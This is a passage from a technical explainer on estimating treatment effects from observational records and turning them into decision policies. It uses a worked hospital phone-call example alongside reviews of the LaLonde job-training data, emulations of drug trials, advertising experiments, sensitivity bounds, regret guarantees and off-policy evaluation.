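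Overlap is easier to check because the records show which kinds of patients got which action. With one feature, the hospital can count the called and uncalled patients of each kind. With dozens of features, an analyst estimates each patient's propensity score and plots its distribution separately for called and uncalled patients. Where only one group appears, the analyst has nobody to compare those patients with. The analyst can drop them (trimming), but then the estimate no longer applies to them.

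A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. For the hospital, a good one is whether patients were admitted in the year before the call, which the call can't have affected. Suppose 50% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones had such an admission. Then 44% of called patients had one, compared with 15% of uncalled patients. This gap shows that the two groups differed before the calls. The gap disappears when the analyst compares equally frail patients.

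None of these checks can prove unconfoundedness, because the same records can arise whether calls help or harm patients. Passing a negative control is still some evidence, because many hidden confounders would also have affected the control. But last year's admissions might look balanced even if nurses favoured patients who had recently started living alone, because that change came too late to affect them.

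Comparing an estimate with a trial is more informative because it brings in new data. But an operator who already has a trial that answers the same question doesn't need the estimate. In Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), Shirley Wang and Sebastian Schneeweiss propose using the comparison to answer a new question. Researchers first reproduce a completed trial from routine records and measure how far their estimate is from the trial's result. They then use the same data and methods for a related question that no trial has answered, and test how the new result would change if it had a similar error.

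Suppose a trial found that calls lowered readmission by 12 points in group B, but the hospital's records, after adjustment, show a fall of 9 points in group B and no effect in group C. If the records understate the effect by the same 3 points in both groups, calls to group C lower readmission by 3 points. The slides label equal error in both groups an "untestable assumption". It is more believable for small changes, such as moving from hip to knee replacement patients with the same two drugs, than for a change of both patient group and comparison drug.

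### LaLonde's job-training data

Researchers have often tested non-experimental methods by applying them to questions that an experiment has already answered. The best-known test, published by the economist Robert LaLonde in 1986, used National Supported Work, an American programme that gave up to 12 months of job training to people with very poor prospects, including former prisoners, people with a history of drug addiction and high school dropouts. Because the programme chose participants at random, LaLonde knew that training had raised men's earnings in 1978 by about $886.

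He then replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys and tried to recover this figure with the statistical methods of the time. The men in the experiment had earned $3,000 on average in 1975, while those in the surveys had averaged $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other. Even after he adjusted for all the recorded variables, training appeared to lower earnings by $805 with one full survey group and by $1,228 with the other.

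*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise with ten estimation methods, most of them modern. It mainly used a subset of 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The two survey groups came from the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID).

| Comparison group | Effect in the experiment | Non-experimental estimates |
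|---|---|---|
| CPS, everyone | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the experiment |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | Clustered around the experiment |
| PSID, everyone | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | All negative |

The experimental figure changes after trimming because trimming also removes some of the trained men. Overlap plots had shown that trimming was needed, because many trained men had propensity scores that no survey man shared, and many survey men had almost no chance of being in the programme. After trimming, the choice of method mattered much less. But agreement between methods showed only that they were estimating the same statistical estimand. In the trimmed PSID data, the methods all gave negative estimates while the experimental estimate was small and positive, although the samples were too small to rule out chance.

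Imbens and Xu ran a negative control by estimating the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data gave an estimate of roughly zero. With both surveys, every method gave a large negative estimate, and trimming did not fix this. The CPS estimates came close to the truth even though the data failed this check, but a researcher without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust those estimates. In LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most modern estimates were negative and missed the experimental result.

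A decision system usually needs effects for particular kinds of people, which are harder to estimate than an average effect. In the experiment, the estimated effects for men with different features ranged from −$236 to $3,817. In the untrimmed CPS data, where one of the best methods had nearly matched the experiment's average, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trained men appeared to lose money from training. A policy that used these estimates would have turned away many people for no good reason. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed, though the non-experimental ones still varied more.

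Imbens and Xu also give an example in which the negative controls strongly supported unconfoundedness. It is a study of how prize size affects the later earnings of Massachusetts lottery players, with records of their earnings for the six years before the win. The result makes sense because prize size depends mostly on luck, and six years of earnings capture a lot about how the players otherwise differed.

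### Thirty-two drug trials

Medical researchers have run the largest set of planned comparisons. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. They copied each trial's entry criteria, treatments and outcomes as closely as they could, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. They registered every protocol before looking at the results.

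| | All 32 trials | The 16 they could copy closely | The other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreed on statistical significance, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These are good results, but they are close to a best case. The team chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, and it defined "close" copies only after the project was under way.

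Some of the mismatches arose because the trials and the database studies measured different effects. Several trials of lung disease treatments made patients stop their usual medication when they joined, which can itself cause a flare-up, and doctors rarely do this in ordinary practice. In one of these trials, IMPACT, the drug had a hazard ratio of 0.85, meaning that bad events happened at 85% of the rate in the comparison group. The database estimate was 1.13, which may still be right for ordinary patients.

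Confounding probably explains others. SAVOR-TIMI compared a diabetes drug with a placebo and found no difference in heart problems (a hazard ratio of 1.00). Claims data contain no placebos, so the claims study compared the new, expensive drug with a cheap older one. Richer patients were presumably more likely to get the new drug, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth. The raw hazard ratio in the claims data was 0.65. Matching patients on all those characteristics raised it to 0.81, only about halfway to the trial's result.

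When a trial and a database analysis disagree, the error may be in the trial. EINSTEIN-PE gave a hazard ratio of 1.12 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.68), while the database analysis gave 0.67. A sister trial of patients with a related condition found 0.68, so the higher estimate in EINSTEIN-PE may have been due to chance.

The project also shows that negative controls don't reliably show whether a database study will match its trial. The team checked 35 outcomes for which it already knew roughly what a drug should do, and 83% came out as expected. The database copy of SAVOR-TIMI passed its check but didn't match the trial's result. The copy of PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, also passed, but it found no benefit where the trial had found a hazard ratio of 0.80. Five of the six failed checks were in copies that agreed well with their trials. In one of these, a heart drug seemed to prevent pneumonia,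 which it shouldn't do, yet its estimated effect on heart problems was close to the trial's.

Researchers can tune an analysis to reproduce a known result, even with a registered protocol, so predictions of unfinished trials are more convincing. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides, the team predicted the results of seven trials, six of which now have results. Four of the six predictions fell inside the trial's 95% interval. In SOUL, a trial of a diabetes pill, the raw records gave a hazard ratio of 0.54 for serious heart problems. After adjustment it was 0.85, and the trial then found 0.86. The two misses were GRADE and COBRRA-VTE. For GRADE, the records showed no effect, but the trial found 0.79. For COBRRA-VTE, the predicted effect was in the right direction but too small, although the team had counted this analysis among its close copies of trials.

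Other researchers' attempts have done somewhat worse. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those above. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that copied their trials most closely, and 59% of the estimates were within 20% of the trial's. A correction to the review (2026) fixed errors in the extracted data, which changed the overall correlation only from 0.59 to 0.58. Only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, and all of them came after the trial had reported, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

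The average error in this review was close to zero. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021), which covered 29 earlier reviews of more ordinary drug studies, also found an average error close to zero, but 43% of its comparisons differed by an amount the paper classed as extreme. Errors in opposite directions cancel out across a whole literature, so a hospital that has only one estimate could still have a large error even when the average is small.

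It would help to know in advance which estimates will fail. Heyard and colleagues re-analysed the drug project in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* and traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier medication, and effects that take a long time to appear. In the larger and more varied review, the best model of this kind explained only about 10% of the variation.

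### Facebook advertising

The results from advertising are much less encouraging. Gordon and Moakler (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 large experiments at Facebook that randomised who could see an advertisement. They tried to recover the effects without the randomisation, using more than 5,000 recorded features of each user, far more data than most advertisers have.

Researchers measured lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raises an outcome, at three stages between a customer's first show of interest and a purchase. They used two methods to estimate it. Double machine learning uses flexible models of both the outcome and who sees the advertisement, while propensity score matching pairs people with similar propensity scores.

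| Stage | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, matching |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 58% | 176% |
| Late | 24% | 64% |

The two methods used the same data, but their estimates differed by a factor of two or three, so at least one must have been badly wrong. Gordon and Moakler conclude that neither could reliably estimate a campaign's effect.

### Why the answers differ

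The three bodies of evidence differ most in how people came to receive the treatment. Many of the drug studies compared two drugs for the same illness, and a doctor's choice between them may depend on habit or on what an insurer covers, which has little to do with how the patient will fare. LaLonde compared people who had joined a programme for the long-term unemployed with a cross-section of American men. Facebook's software picks an audience for each advertisement through a complicated process that keeps changing. To find the advertisement's effect, an analyst has to adjust for that process, and even thousands of features aren't enough if they leave out what the software responded to.

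The size of the effect matters too. If an advertisement raises purchases only slightly, a small remaining difference between the people who saw it and those who didn't can affect purchases more than the advertisement does. A drug that halves the rate of blood clots leaves more room for error.

Wang and Schneeweiss also chose their cases differently, looking for trials that their data could reproduce and dropping candidates with too few patients or poor balance on important characteristics. An operator could apply the same tests before relying on an estimate, but many questions would fail them.

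By these standards, the hospital's question is hard to answer. It compares a call with no call, which is more like comparing training with no training than comparing one drug with another, and nurses chose to call the people they were worried about. But the hospital can ask the nurses what worried them. For Facebook's analysts, a log of the probability that each user would see each advertisement would have been more useful.

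### Bounds

An operator who doubts an assumption can drop it and see what the data still show. For group B, with frailty unrecorded, the effect could then be anywhere from a 35.5-point fall in readmissions to a 64.5-point rise, as calculated earlier. A trial of the same 1,000 patients would give an interval only about 10 points wide.

Weaker assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the nurses credibly report that they called the patients who worried them most. The hospital might then assume that the called patients would be at least as likely to return as the uncalled patients if both groups were called, or if neither was. Of the called patients, 33.5% returned, so at most 33.5% of the whole group would return if everyone got a call. Of the uncalled patients, 16.5% returned, so at least 16.5% of the whole group would return if nobody did. The raw difference between the groups, 17 points,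 is therefore an upper bound on how much calls raise readmission.

The range now runs from a 35.5-point fall to a 17-point rise. If the hospital also assumed that a call never causes a readmission, the upper end would be zero, but the hospital would then have assumed that calls do no harm rather than learned it.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis allows for a limited amount of hidden confounding, whereas the adjustment formula allows for none and bounds allow for any amount. One common version uses a number Λ (lambda) to limit how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the past decisions. Nurses called 38% of group B, so the odds of a call were 0.38 / 0.62, or about 0.61. Λ = 2 means that if the hospital knew everything relevant about a patient in this group, her odds of a call would be between half and twice that figure. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

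This limits how different the called and uncalled patients can be. With Λ = 2, the share of uncalled patients who would have returned after a call is at least 16.7%, half the share of called patients who returned. The share of called patients who would have returned without a call is at most 32.9%, twice the share of uncalled patients who returned. If everyone got a call, at least 127 + 104 = 231 patients would return. If nobody did, at most 102 + 125 = 227 would, so even in the case most favourable to calls, they cause about 4 readmissions.

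| Λ | Effect of calling all of group B, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 more readmissions |
| 1.5 | 7 more to 29 more |
| 2 | 0.4 more to 41 more |
| 3 | 9 fewer to 49 more |
| 6.5 | 27 fewer to 57 more |
| No limit | 35.5 fewer to 64.5 more |

The conclusion that calls do harm therefore holds only up to a Λ of about 2. This limit doesn't show whether the real confounding is weaker or stronger than that, but here it is much stronger. Nurses called 80% of frail patients, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 6.5 times the odds for the whole group.

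An analyst can't learn Λ from the records, because it describes what they leave out. The analyst can get a rough idea of it by removing a recorded feature, such as age, and measuring how much that changes the odds of a call. If the strongest recorded feature changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a hidden feature that changes them by a factor of 6 might seem unlikely, unless the nurses were reacting to something that wasn't in the files. The hospital could also ask a doctor to read the notes of 100 patients and judge how frail each one was. That would probably reveal the problem, and the hospital could then record frailty for everyone.

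Randomised trials can also need sensitivity analysis, because a hospital can randomise whom it phones but not who picks up. In *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, Park, Lu and Yang (2026) study this problem using an Oregon lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. They wanted to know how winning affected the mental health of people who would enrol only if they won. But some winners who enrolled would have got insurance anyway, and nobody can tell them apart from those who enrolled only because they won. A standard solution assumes that the two groups have the same average outcomes if their recorded features are the same. Park and colleagues find that even modest departures from this assumption make the results compatible with no effect.

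They also show that a sensitivity analysis can be more pessimistic than necessary. In one example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the people in the observed group are of the kind that interests the researchers. An analysis that uses only the average and range of the group's outcomes puts the average outcome for people of this kind between 0.17 and 0.83. Using the full distribution, with the same limit on hidden differences, narrows this to between 0.33 and 0.67.

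### Policies that allow for hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018) build the sensitivity analysis into the choice of policy. Their method starts from a baseline policy, usually what the operator does now. For every alternative, it finds the worst result compared with the baseline that any hidden confounding within the stated limit could produce, and it picks the alternative whose worst result is best. For a hospital that wants few readmissions, it chooses the policy π that minimises

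the largest possible value, within Λ, of (readmissions under π − readmissions under the baseline)

The baseline always scores zero. The method therefore never picks a policy that could do worse than the baseline, as long as the real confounding is within the limit and the sample is large enough for chance errors not to matter.

Suppose the hospital has recently started calling everyone in group B, and a manager who has seen last year's records wants to stop. With Λ = 1.5, the method calculates that stopping would prevent at least 70 readmissions, so it recommends stopping. With Λ = 3, it calculates that stopping could cause up to 93, so it recommends continuing the calls. In fact, stopping would cause 120, so a hospital that chose 1.5 would have 120 more readmissions despite a mathematical guarantee of improvement.

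The choice of baseline also matters, since the method favors current practice whether or not that practice is good. If the hospital were calling nobody in group B, the method would recommend calling nobody at every value of Λ, because last year's records never rule out that calls do harm.

Park and colleagues instead pick the policy with the best worst-case outcome, regardless of what the operator does now. With Λ = 3, up to 61% of group B might return if everyone got a call, and up to 29% if nobody did. Their rule would therefore stop the calls, while Kallus and Zhou's would keep them, even with the same records and Λ.

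People have to choose the rule, the baseline and Λ, because no calculation can determine them. Choosing Λ is a judgment about facts, so the people who know how the past decisions were made should have the most say in it. They should settle it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants to stop the calls could try different values of Λ until one supported stopping them. Whoever is responsible for the patients should decide how much weight to give the worst case, because that is a judgment about values. Kern and colleagues consider robust policies a promising research direction, but also say that unverifiable assumptions should be a "red flag" when a decision affects someone's health, safety or legal position.

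## Turning the target quantity into a trained policy

Suppose the hospital has recorded frailty and has good reason to think that nothing else influenced both the nurses' choices and readmission. It can then use last year's records to estimate the effect of a call. It still needs a policy, and there are two common ways to get one.

The first is to estimate the effect for each kind of patient and call everyone whose estimate is above a threshold. If the hospital can make as many calls as it likes, the threshold is the smallest benefit that justifies a nurse's time. If it can make only 1,000 calls, it calls the 1,000 patients with the largest estimated effects.

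Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend first testing whether treatment effects vary, and stopping if there is no credible sign that they do. Estimated effects always differ between groups, if only by chance, and ranking patients by chance differences gains nothing. Even real variation may be of little use. In their HIV trial example, effects seemed to vary across the population, but this helped little in choosing individual patients.

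The second way is to decide in advance which rules the hospital would be willing to use, estimate the policy value of each, and pick the best. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives several reasons for restricting the rules. There may be a budget, or fairness may require that only certain features affect the decision. Emergency staff may need a rule simple enough to apply in the field, such as a small decision tree.

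### Estimating the value of a rule

The inverse-probability weights from the adjustment formula can estimate the value of any rule π:

estimated value = average of Y × 1[D = π(X)] / P(D = π(X), given X)

The term 1[D = π(X)] is 1 for patients whom the nurses happened to treat as the rule says and 0 for the others. The rule's estimated value therefore comes only from patients whose actual treatment agreed with it, each weighted by one divided by the chance of that treatment. Since Y counts readmissions, the hospital wants the lowest value. For group B, with 400 frail and 600 robust patients, the expected results are:

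| Rule | Patients whose treatment agreed with it | Estimated readmissions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Call everyone | 320 frail, 60 robust | 156 + 24 = 180 |
| Call only the frail | 320 frail, 540 robust | 156 + 60 = 216 |
| Call only the robust | 80 frail, 60 robust | 240 + 24 = 264 |
| Call nobody | 80 frail, 540 robust | 240 + 60 = 300 |

If the nurses had time for only 400 calls in this group, the hospital would drop the first and third rules from the class and choose to call the frail.

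These estimates depend on knowing how likely each past call was. A doubly robust method also uses a model of the outcomes, and gives each patient a score:

score = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D × (Y − m₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − D) × (Y − m₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the model's predicted readmission rates with and without a call, and e is the propensity score. The first two terms are the model's estimate of the effect. The other two correct that estimate using the model's errors on the recorded outcomes, weighted as before. The hospital adds up the scores of the patients each rule would call and chooses the rule with the lowest total.

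The name refers to the average score being right if either the outcome model or the propensity score is right. Among robust patients, a call lowers readmission from 10% to 4%. Suppose an analyst uses an outcome model that wrongly predicts that 10% of robust patients return even with a call, thinks the nurses called 20% of robust patients when they called 10%, or makes both mistakes.

| Mistake | Estimated fall, weights alone | Estimated fall, doubly robust |
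|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 6 points |
| Outcome model | 6 points | 6 points |
| Propensity score | 9.25 points | 6 points |
| Both | 9.25 points | 3 points |

Analysts usually fit the two models on some patients and calculate scores for others, so that no patient's score depends on a model that has memorised that patient's outcome. Finding the best rule is then a weighted classification problem. The software predicts the sign of each patient's score, and a mistake counts more when the score is far from zero.

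### Regret

With a limited number of records, the hospital may pick the wrong rule. Regret measures how much this costs:

regret = value of the best rule in the class − value of the chosen rule

Value here means something the operator wants more of, such as readmissions prevented. If the hospital may call only one of groups A, B and C, and it picks C, its regret is 120 − 30 = 90 readmissions. The small trial described earlier led the hospital to prevent 98 readmissions on average, so the expected regret is 120 − 98 = 22.

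Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of regret as compensation. If an operator had to repay people for whatever they lost through wrong assignments, the worst-case regret would be the most it could owe.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) prove the best-known guarantee for the second way of choosing a policy. If an analyst picks the rule with the best inverse-probability estimate, expected regret is at most a constant times √(d/n), whatever the true effects are. Here n is the number of cases and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can divide in every possible way. Rules of the form "call everyone above some age" have a VC dimension of 1, because with two patients of different ages they can never pick only the younger one. A class that allows any combination of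 groups A, B and C has a VC dimension of 3.

Four times as much data halves the bound, and a class with four times the VC dimension needs four times as much data for the same bound. *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2020) extends the result to a related setting and finds that no method of learning from data can make worst-case regret shrink faster.

Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that:

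- outcomes stay within known limits
- past decisions were unconfounded, given the recorded features
- the analyst knows the probability of each past decision
- every kind of case had at least some fixed chance of each action
- the class of rules has a finite VC dimension

These conditions suit a randomised trial or a logged policy. Athey and Wager obtain the same rate when the analyst has to estimate the past probabilities, as the hospital does. They use doubly robust scores and require the product of the outcome model's and propensity model's errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, so one model can learn slowly if the other learns quickly. They also cover some cases of hidden confounding where there is a suitable natural experiment. But their guarantee applies only once the sample is large enough, and it doesn't give a practical figure for that size. It also requires software that finds the best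 rule in the class, which can be hard to compute.

Neither result requires the analyst to estimate effects accurately for every kind of patient. This is an advantage because finding a nearly best rule among a few simple ones can be much easier than learning how the effect varies with dozens of features.

The drawback is that the bounds compare the chosen rule only with others in the same class. Suppose the hospital allows only two rules, calling the patients at highest risk first or calling those at lowest risk first. It would correctly pick the first rule and call group C. Its regret within the class would be zero, but it would prevent 90 fewer readmissions than if it had called group B.

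A larger class doesn't solve this without a further assumption. In a result by Stoye that Opocher reviews, a planner wants to use a continuous feature, such as exact blood pressure, and assumes nothing about how effects vary with it. Virtually no two patients have the same value, so one patient's result might reveal nothing about another's. If the planner is also unsure of outcomes under both actions, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is to ignore the data and toss a coin. To get a useful policy, the planner has to assume that similar patients respond somewhat similarly, or else limit the rules under consideration.

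Designers may also have to choose between adding features and adding people to the sample. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, re-analysed a trial of cash grants to small entrepreneurs in rural India, who had ranked each other's business skills. Using the rankings to choose recipients raised estimated welfare by a few per cent. The trial averaged five rankers' views, but with a limited budget, two rankers and a larger sample would have been better. The hospital would face the same choice if it had to pay doctors to grade every patient's frailty.

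Opocher also stresses that a regret bound limits a method's average regret over the samples it might have received. The policy learned from last year's records could still be poor. The usual theory further assumes that the new patients come from the same population as the old ones. If the files omit frailty, both routes will recommend calling nobody in group B. The bound doesn't account for the readmissions this would cause, so the hospital would need something like the worst-case policies of the previous section.

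### Sixty robust patients

Group B satisfies the overlap condition, but only weakly. Nurses called only 60 of its 600 robust patients, so the estimate for all 600 depends on those 60. Each of them counts as 10 patients, while a called frail patient counts as 1.25. On average 2.4 of the 60 return, but in about 9% of samples of this size nobody would, and in another 9% five or more would.

The standard error of the readmission rate among called robust patients is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 6 points. Including the chance error among uncalled robust patients raises the standard error of the effect to 2.8 points. The standard error for frail patients is larger, about 6 points, but their effect is 21 points, so the hospital is unlikely to make a mistake about them.

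The estimate for the robust patients matters because their calls could go to group C instead. Even if the hospital knew for certain that a call lowers readmission by 3 points in group C, the estimated benefit for robust patients in group B would fall below 3 points by chance about one time in seven. The hospital would then move 600 calls to group C and prevent 18 fewer readmissions.

With weaker overlap, the estimate quickly becomes too noisy to use. If the nurses had called only 1% of robust patients, those 6 patients would each count as 100, and the standard error of their readmission rate would be 8 points. An analyst could cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this introduces bias. Capping them at 5 would count the original 60 patients as 300 instead of 600 and halve their estimated readmission rate. A doubly robust method can rely on its outcome model, but that model may then be extrapolating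 to robust patients from what happened to frail ones. It would be better to call additional robust patients at random, or to acknowledge that the records are not enough to decide whether to call them.

### Better estimates and worse decisions

Even with unlimited data, the most accurate model of effects may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose the hospital can now make as many calls as it likes, but considers a call worthwhile only if it lowers readmission by more than 2 points. It should then call groups B and C but not A. Suppose also that its managers want a simple formula, so they require the estimated effect to be a linear function of baseline risk.

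| Group | Baseline risk | True fall in readmission | Best-fitting line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 point | 5.0 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 12 points | 5.3 | 3 |
| C | 60% | 3 points | 5.7 | 6 |

The best-fitting line has a total squared error of 68, compared with 90 for the other line. But it puts the effect above 2 points in every group, so the nurses would make 1,000 calls to group A to prevent 10 readmissions. The other line gets all three decisions right, even though it badly underestimates the effect in group B. This can happen because squared error penalises errors of the same size equally in every group, even though an error changes a decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold.

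Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, prove a general version of this. For any neural network of fixed design, there is some true pattern of effects for which the network's best approximation leads to worse decisions than another setting of the same network. The theorem doesn't establish how common such patterns are. If the model can represent the true effects exactly, the problem disappears, and acting when the effect is above the threshold is optimal. But developers often restrict their models to make them fairer, easier to explain or less sensitive to noise.

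Their remedy is to train the model on a mixture of the two aims, minimising

(1 − γ) × average squared error in the effects − γ × estimated policy value

Setting γ (gamma) to 0 gives ordinary effect estimation, and setting it to 1 gives pure policy learning. With the hospital's numbers, the second line scores better on this objective than the best-fitting one once γ is above about 0.96. Policy value is hard to optimise because it jumps when a case crosses the threshold. The method therefore trains a second network to find the regions where the first network has the wrong sign, then retrains the first network there.

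In simulations, raising γ improved decisions while making the effect estimates only slightly less accurate. On data from 64,000 customers in an email marketing experiment, the estimated response rate was 14.5% under the original policy that produced the data, 17.4% with ordinary effect estimation and about 18% with γ at 0.98. The paper's text describes a 24% improvement over ordinary estimation, but its table shows that this is the improvement over the original policy. The gain from changing γ is about 4%, and the result with ordinary estimation varied noticeably between runs.

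The adjusted estimates also need to be read carefully. Frauen and colleagues want doctors to be able to treat them as approximate effects and weigh them against side effects. A doctor who read the second line this way would think calls help group C twice as much as they do.

### Choosing who gets a heart

When only one item is being allocated, all that matters is who ranks first. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) studies models that predict how long a transplanted heart will last. Researchers usually judge these models by the C-index, the share of pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who will do better.

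In the paper's example, 100 patients would get between 1 and 100 units of benefit from a heart, and a model ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst patient first. Its C-index is 0.98, far above the roughly 0.6 that real models achieve. But a hospital that gave the heart to the patient ranked first would get 1 unit of benefit, while choosing at random would give about 50 on average. The paper proves that even a C-index close to 1 doesn't guarantee a better result than choosing at random.

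Zilberstein and colleagues instead score a model mainly on the patients it ranks highest. In the simplest version, the score is the survival time of the model's first choice divided by the longest survival time of any candidate. Their method uses an existing survival model to fill in the survival times missing from the records, then trains a second model with extra penalties for mistakes near the top of the ranking.

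They tested it on American heart transplant records, hiding some known survival times to imitate incomplete data. Four standard models scored between 22% and 29%. A model that gave every patient the same forecast, making its first choice arbitrary, scored 23%. After retraining, the four models scored between 40% and 49%, though results varied a lot between test samples. Their C-indices rose only from about 0.63 to 0.64, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have seen almost no improvement.

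The paper translates the gain into nearly 50,000 extra years of life annually in the United States. It extrapolates this figure from past recipients, based on 4,000 transplants a year with a median survival of 12 years. The estimate seems to assume that the gain from choosing one best patient would apply to every heart, although the best candidates would soon run out.

Even with better ranking, designers still need to choose the right quantity to predict. The models predict survival after a transplant, but the effect of a transplant is the difference between survival with and without one. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that the two are close for hearts because patients on the waiting list usually don't live long without a transplant. That is a causal assumption about Y(0), and it would be less believable for an organ whose patients can live for years on other treatment.

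### Can a biased model decide well?

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that good decisions may require neither accurate nor unbiased effect estimates. This challenges Kern and colleagues' view that estimation is meaningless without identification. The estimates only need to fall on the right side of a threshold or produce the right ranking. If a call is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds 2 points, a model that estimates group B's benefit at 40 points leads to the same decision as one that correctly estimates it at 12.

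They add that confounded data are often cheap and plentiful, while experiments are expensive and small. An unbiased estimate from a small experiment may fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance more often than a biased estimate from a large dataset. Correcting the bias can therefore make decisions worse if the correction adds enough noise. Bias can even help, for example when an advertiser's data exaggerate the effect on likely buyers. If likely buyers do respond most, the exaggeration makes them easier to identify.

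Suppose, for example, that the hospital has enough years of records to make chance errors negligible, but the records don't include frailty. The table gives two possible sets of results. A negative number means that calls seem to cause readmissions.

| Fall in readmission | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 point | 12 points | 3 points |
| Records in the first case | −5 | 4 | −2 |
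| Records in the second case | −4 | −17 | −2 |

In the first case, every estimate is badly wrong and two have the wrong sign. But group B still ranks first, so the hospital calls that group and prevents 120 readmissions. A hospital that insisted on identification would have relied on the small randomised trial, which was unbiased but led to only 98 prevented readmissions on average.

In the second case, the nurses' preference for frail patients distorts the estimate for group B much more than the estimates for the other groups. Group B ranks last, and the hospital calls group C and prevents 30 readmissions.

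The estimates put B above C as long as the bias against calls is less than 9 points larger in B than in C, since 9 points is the true difference between their effects. In the first case the biases are 8 and 5 points, so B stays above C. In the second they are 29 and 5, so the order is reversed. A bias that is the same in every group never changes the ranking, but it can lead to wrong decisions when they depend on a threshold. If the first hospital could call everyone for free, it would wrongly leave out groups A and C, and 40 more patients would return.

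The hospital therefore needs a reason to believe it is in the first case, which the records can't provide because they contain the estimates but not their biases. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest that the biases should leave the ranking unchanged if past decision-makers were more likely to select people who stood to gain more. They offer this as an intuition and leave the mathematics to future research.

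The nurses in group B are a counterexample. They mostly chose frail patients, who benefit more from a call than robust patients do. Yet calls look harmful in the raw records, because frail patients were also more likely to return even without a call. In advertising, the bias usually runs in the opposite direction, because companies show advertisements to people who were likely to buy anyway. To know the direction of the bias, one would need to know how the people selected in the past would have fared without the intervention, which is much the same knowledge that unconfoundedness requires.

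Their best evidence comes from an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million users, 85% of whom could see the advertisement. They trained one model to estimate the advertisement's effect and another, using only the control group, to predict who would buy without seeing it. The second model was at least as good at choosing whom to target, although it had less than a sixth of the data. Buying is easier to predict than the effect of an advertisement, and the same features happened to predict both. The simple model based on baseline risk did well in the student reminder trials for a similar reason.

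This is good evidence that an operator can sometimes rank people without estimating effects. It is weaker evidence for using confounded data, because the control group was chosen at random, so the second model gave an unconfounded estimate of baseline risk. The randomisation also made it possible to tell which model was better. Fernández-Loría and Provost acknowledge that predicting outcomes has worked poorly elsewhere, for example when companies try to keep customers whom a phone call might drive away.

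So the objection does show that a good decision doesn't always require an identified effect. A hospital could replace unconfoundedness with the weaker assumption that the bias in group B is less than 9 points worse than in group C, and defend it by asking the nurses whether they chose patients the same way in both groups. But the hospital would need to know roughly how far apart the true effects are to determine how much bias it could tolerate.

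The operator could also test the policy. Fernández-Loría and Provost encourage operators to run randomised experiments on their targeting policies, including those built from non-causal models. They point out that evaluating a policy usually takes much less data than training an accurate model of effects, since the operator has to estimate only how well the whole policy performs.

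## Checking the policy in use

Suppose the hospital can make 400 calls to patients in group B and decides to call the 400 who are frail. It can test this policy on last year's records and then in a trial. A policy that passes both tests can still stop working later, so the hospital also needs to know what to monitor.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would have done. The simplest version, the inverse-probability formula, gave an estimate of 216 readmissions per 1,000 if nurses called only the frail patients. The hospital mainly wants to know whether that policy is better than what the nurses already do. Last year they made 380 calls in group B and 229 patients returned, so the policy would prevent about 13 more readmissions with 20 more calls.

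The nurses' choices agreed with the policy for 860 of the 1,000 patients. Only the other 140 matter for the comparison: 80 frail patients whom nobody called and 60 robust patients whom somebody did. In percentage points, the gain is

0.08 × 21 − 0.06 × 6 = 1.3

The standard error of this gain is about 0.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 23 readmissions prevented. The policy's value alone has a standard error of 1.3 points, as large as the gain itself, so it is much better to estimate the difference directly.

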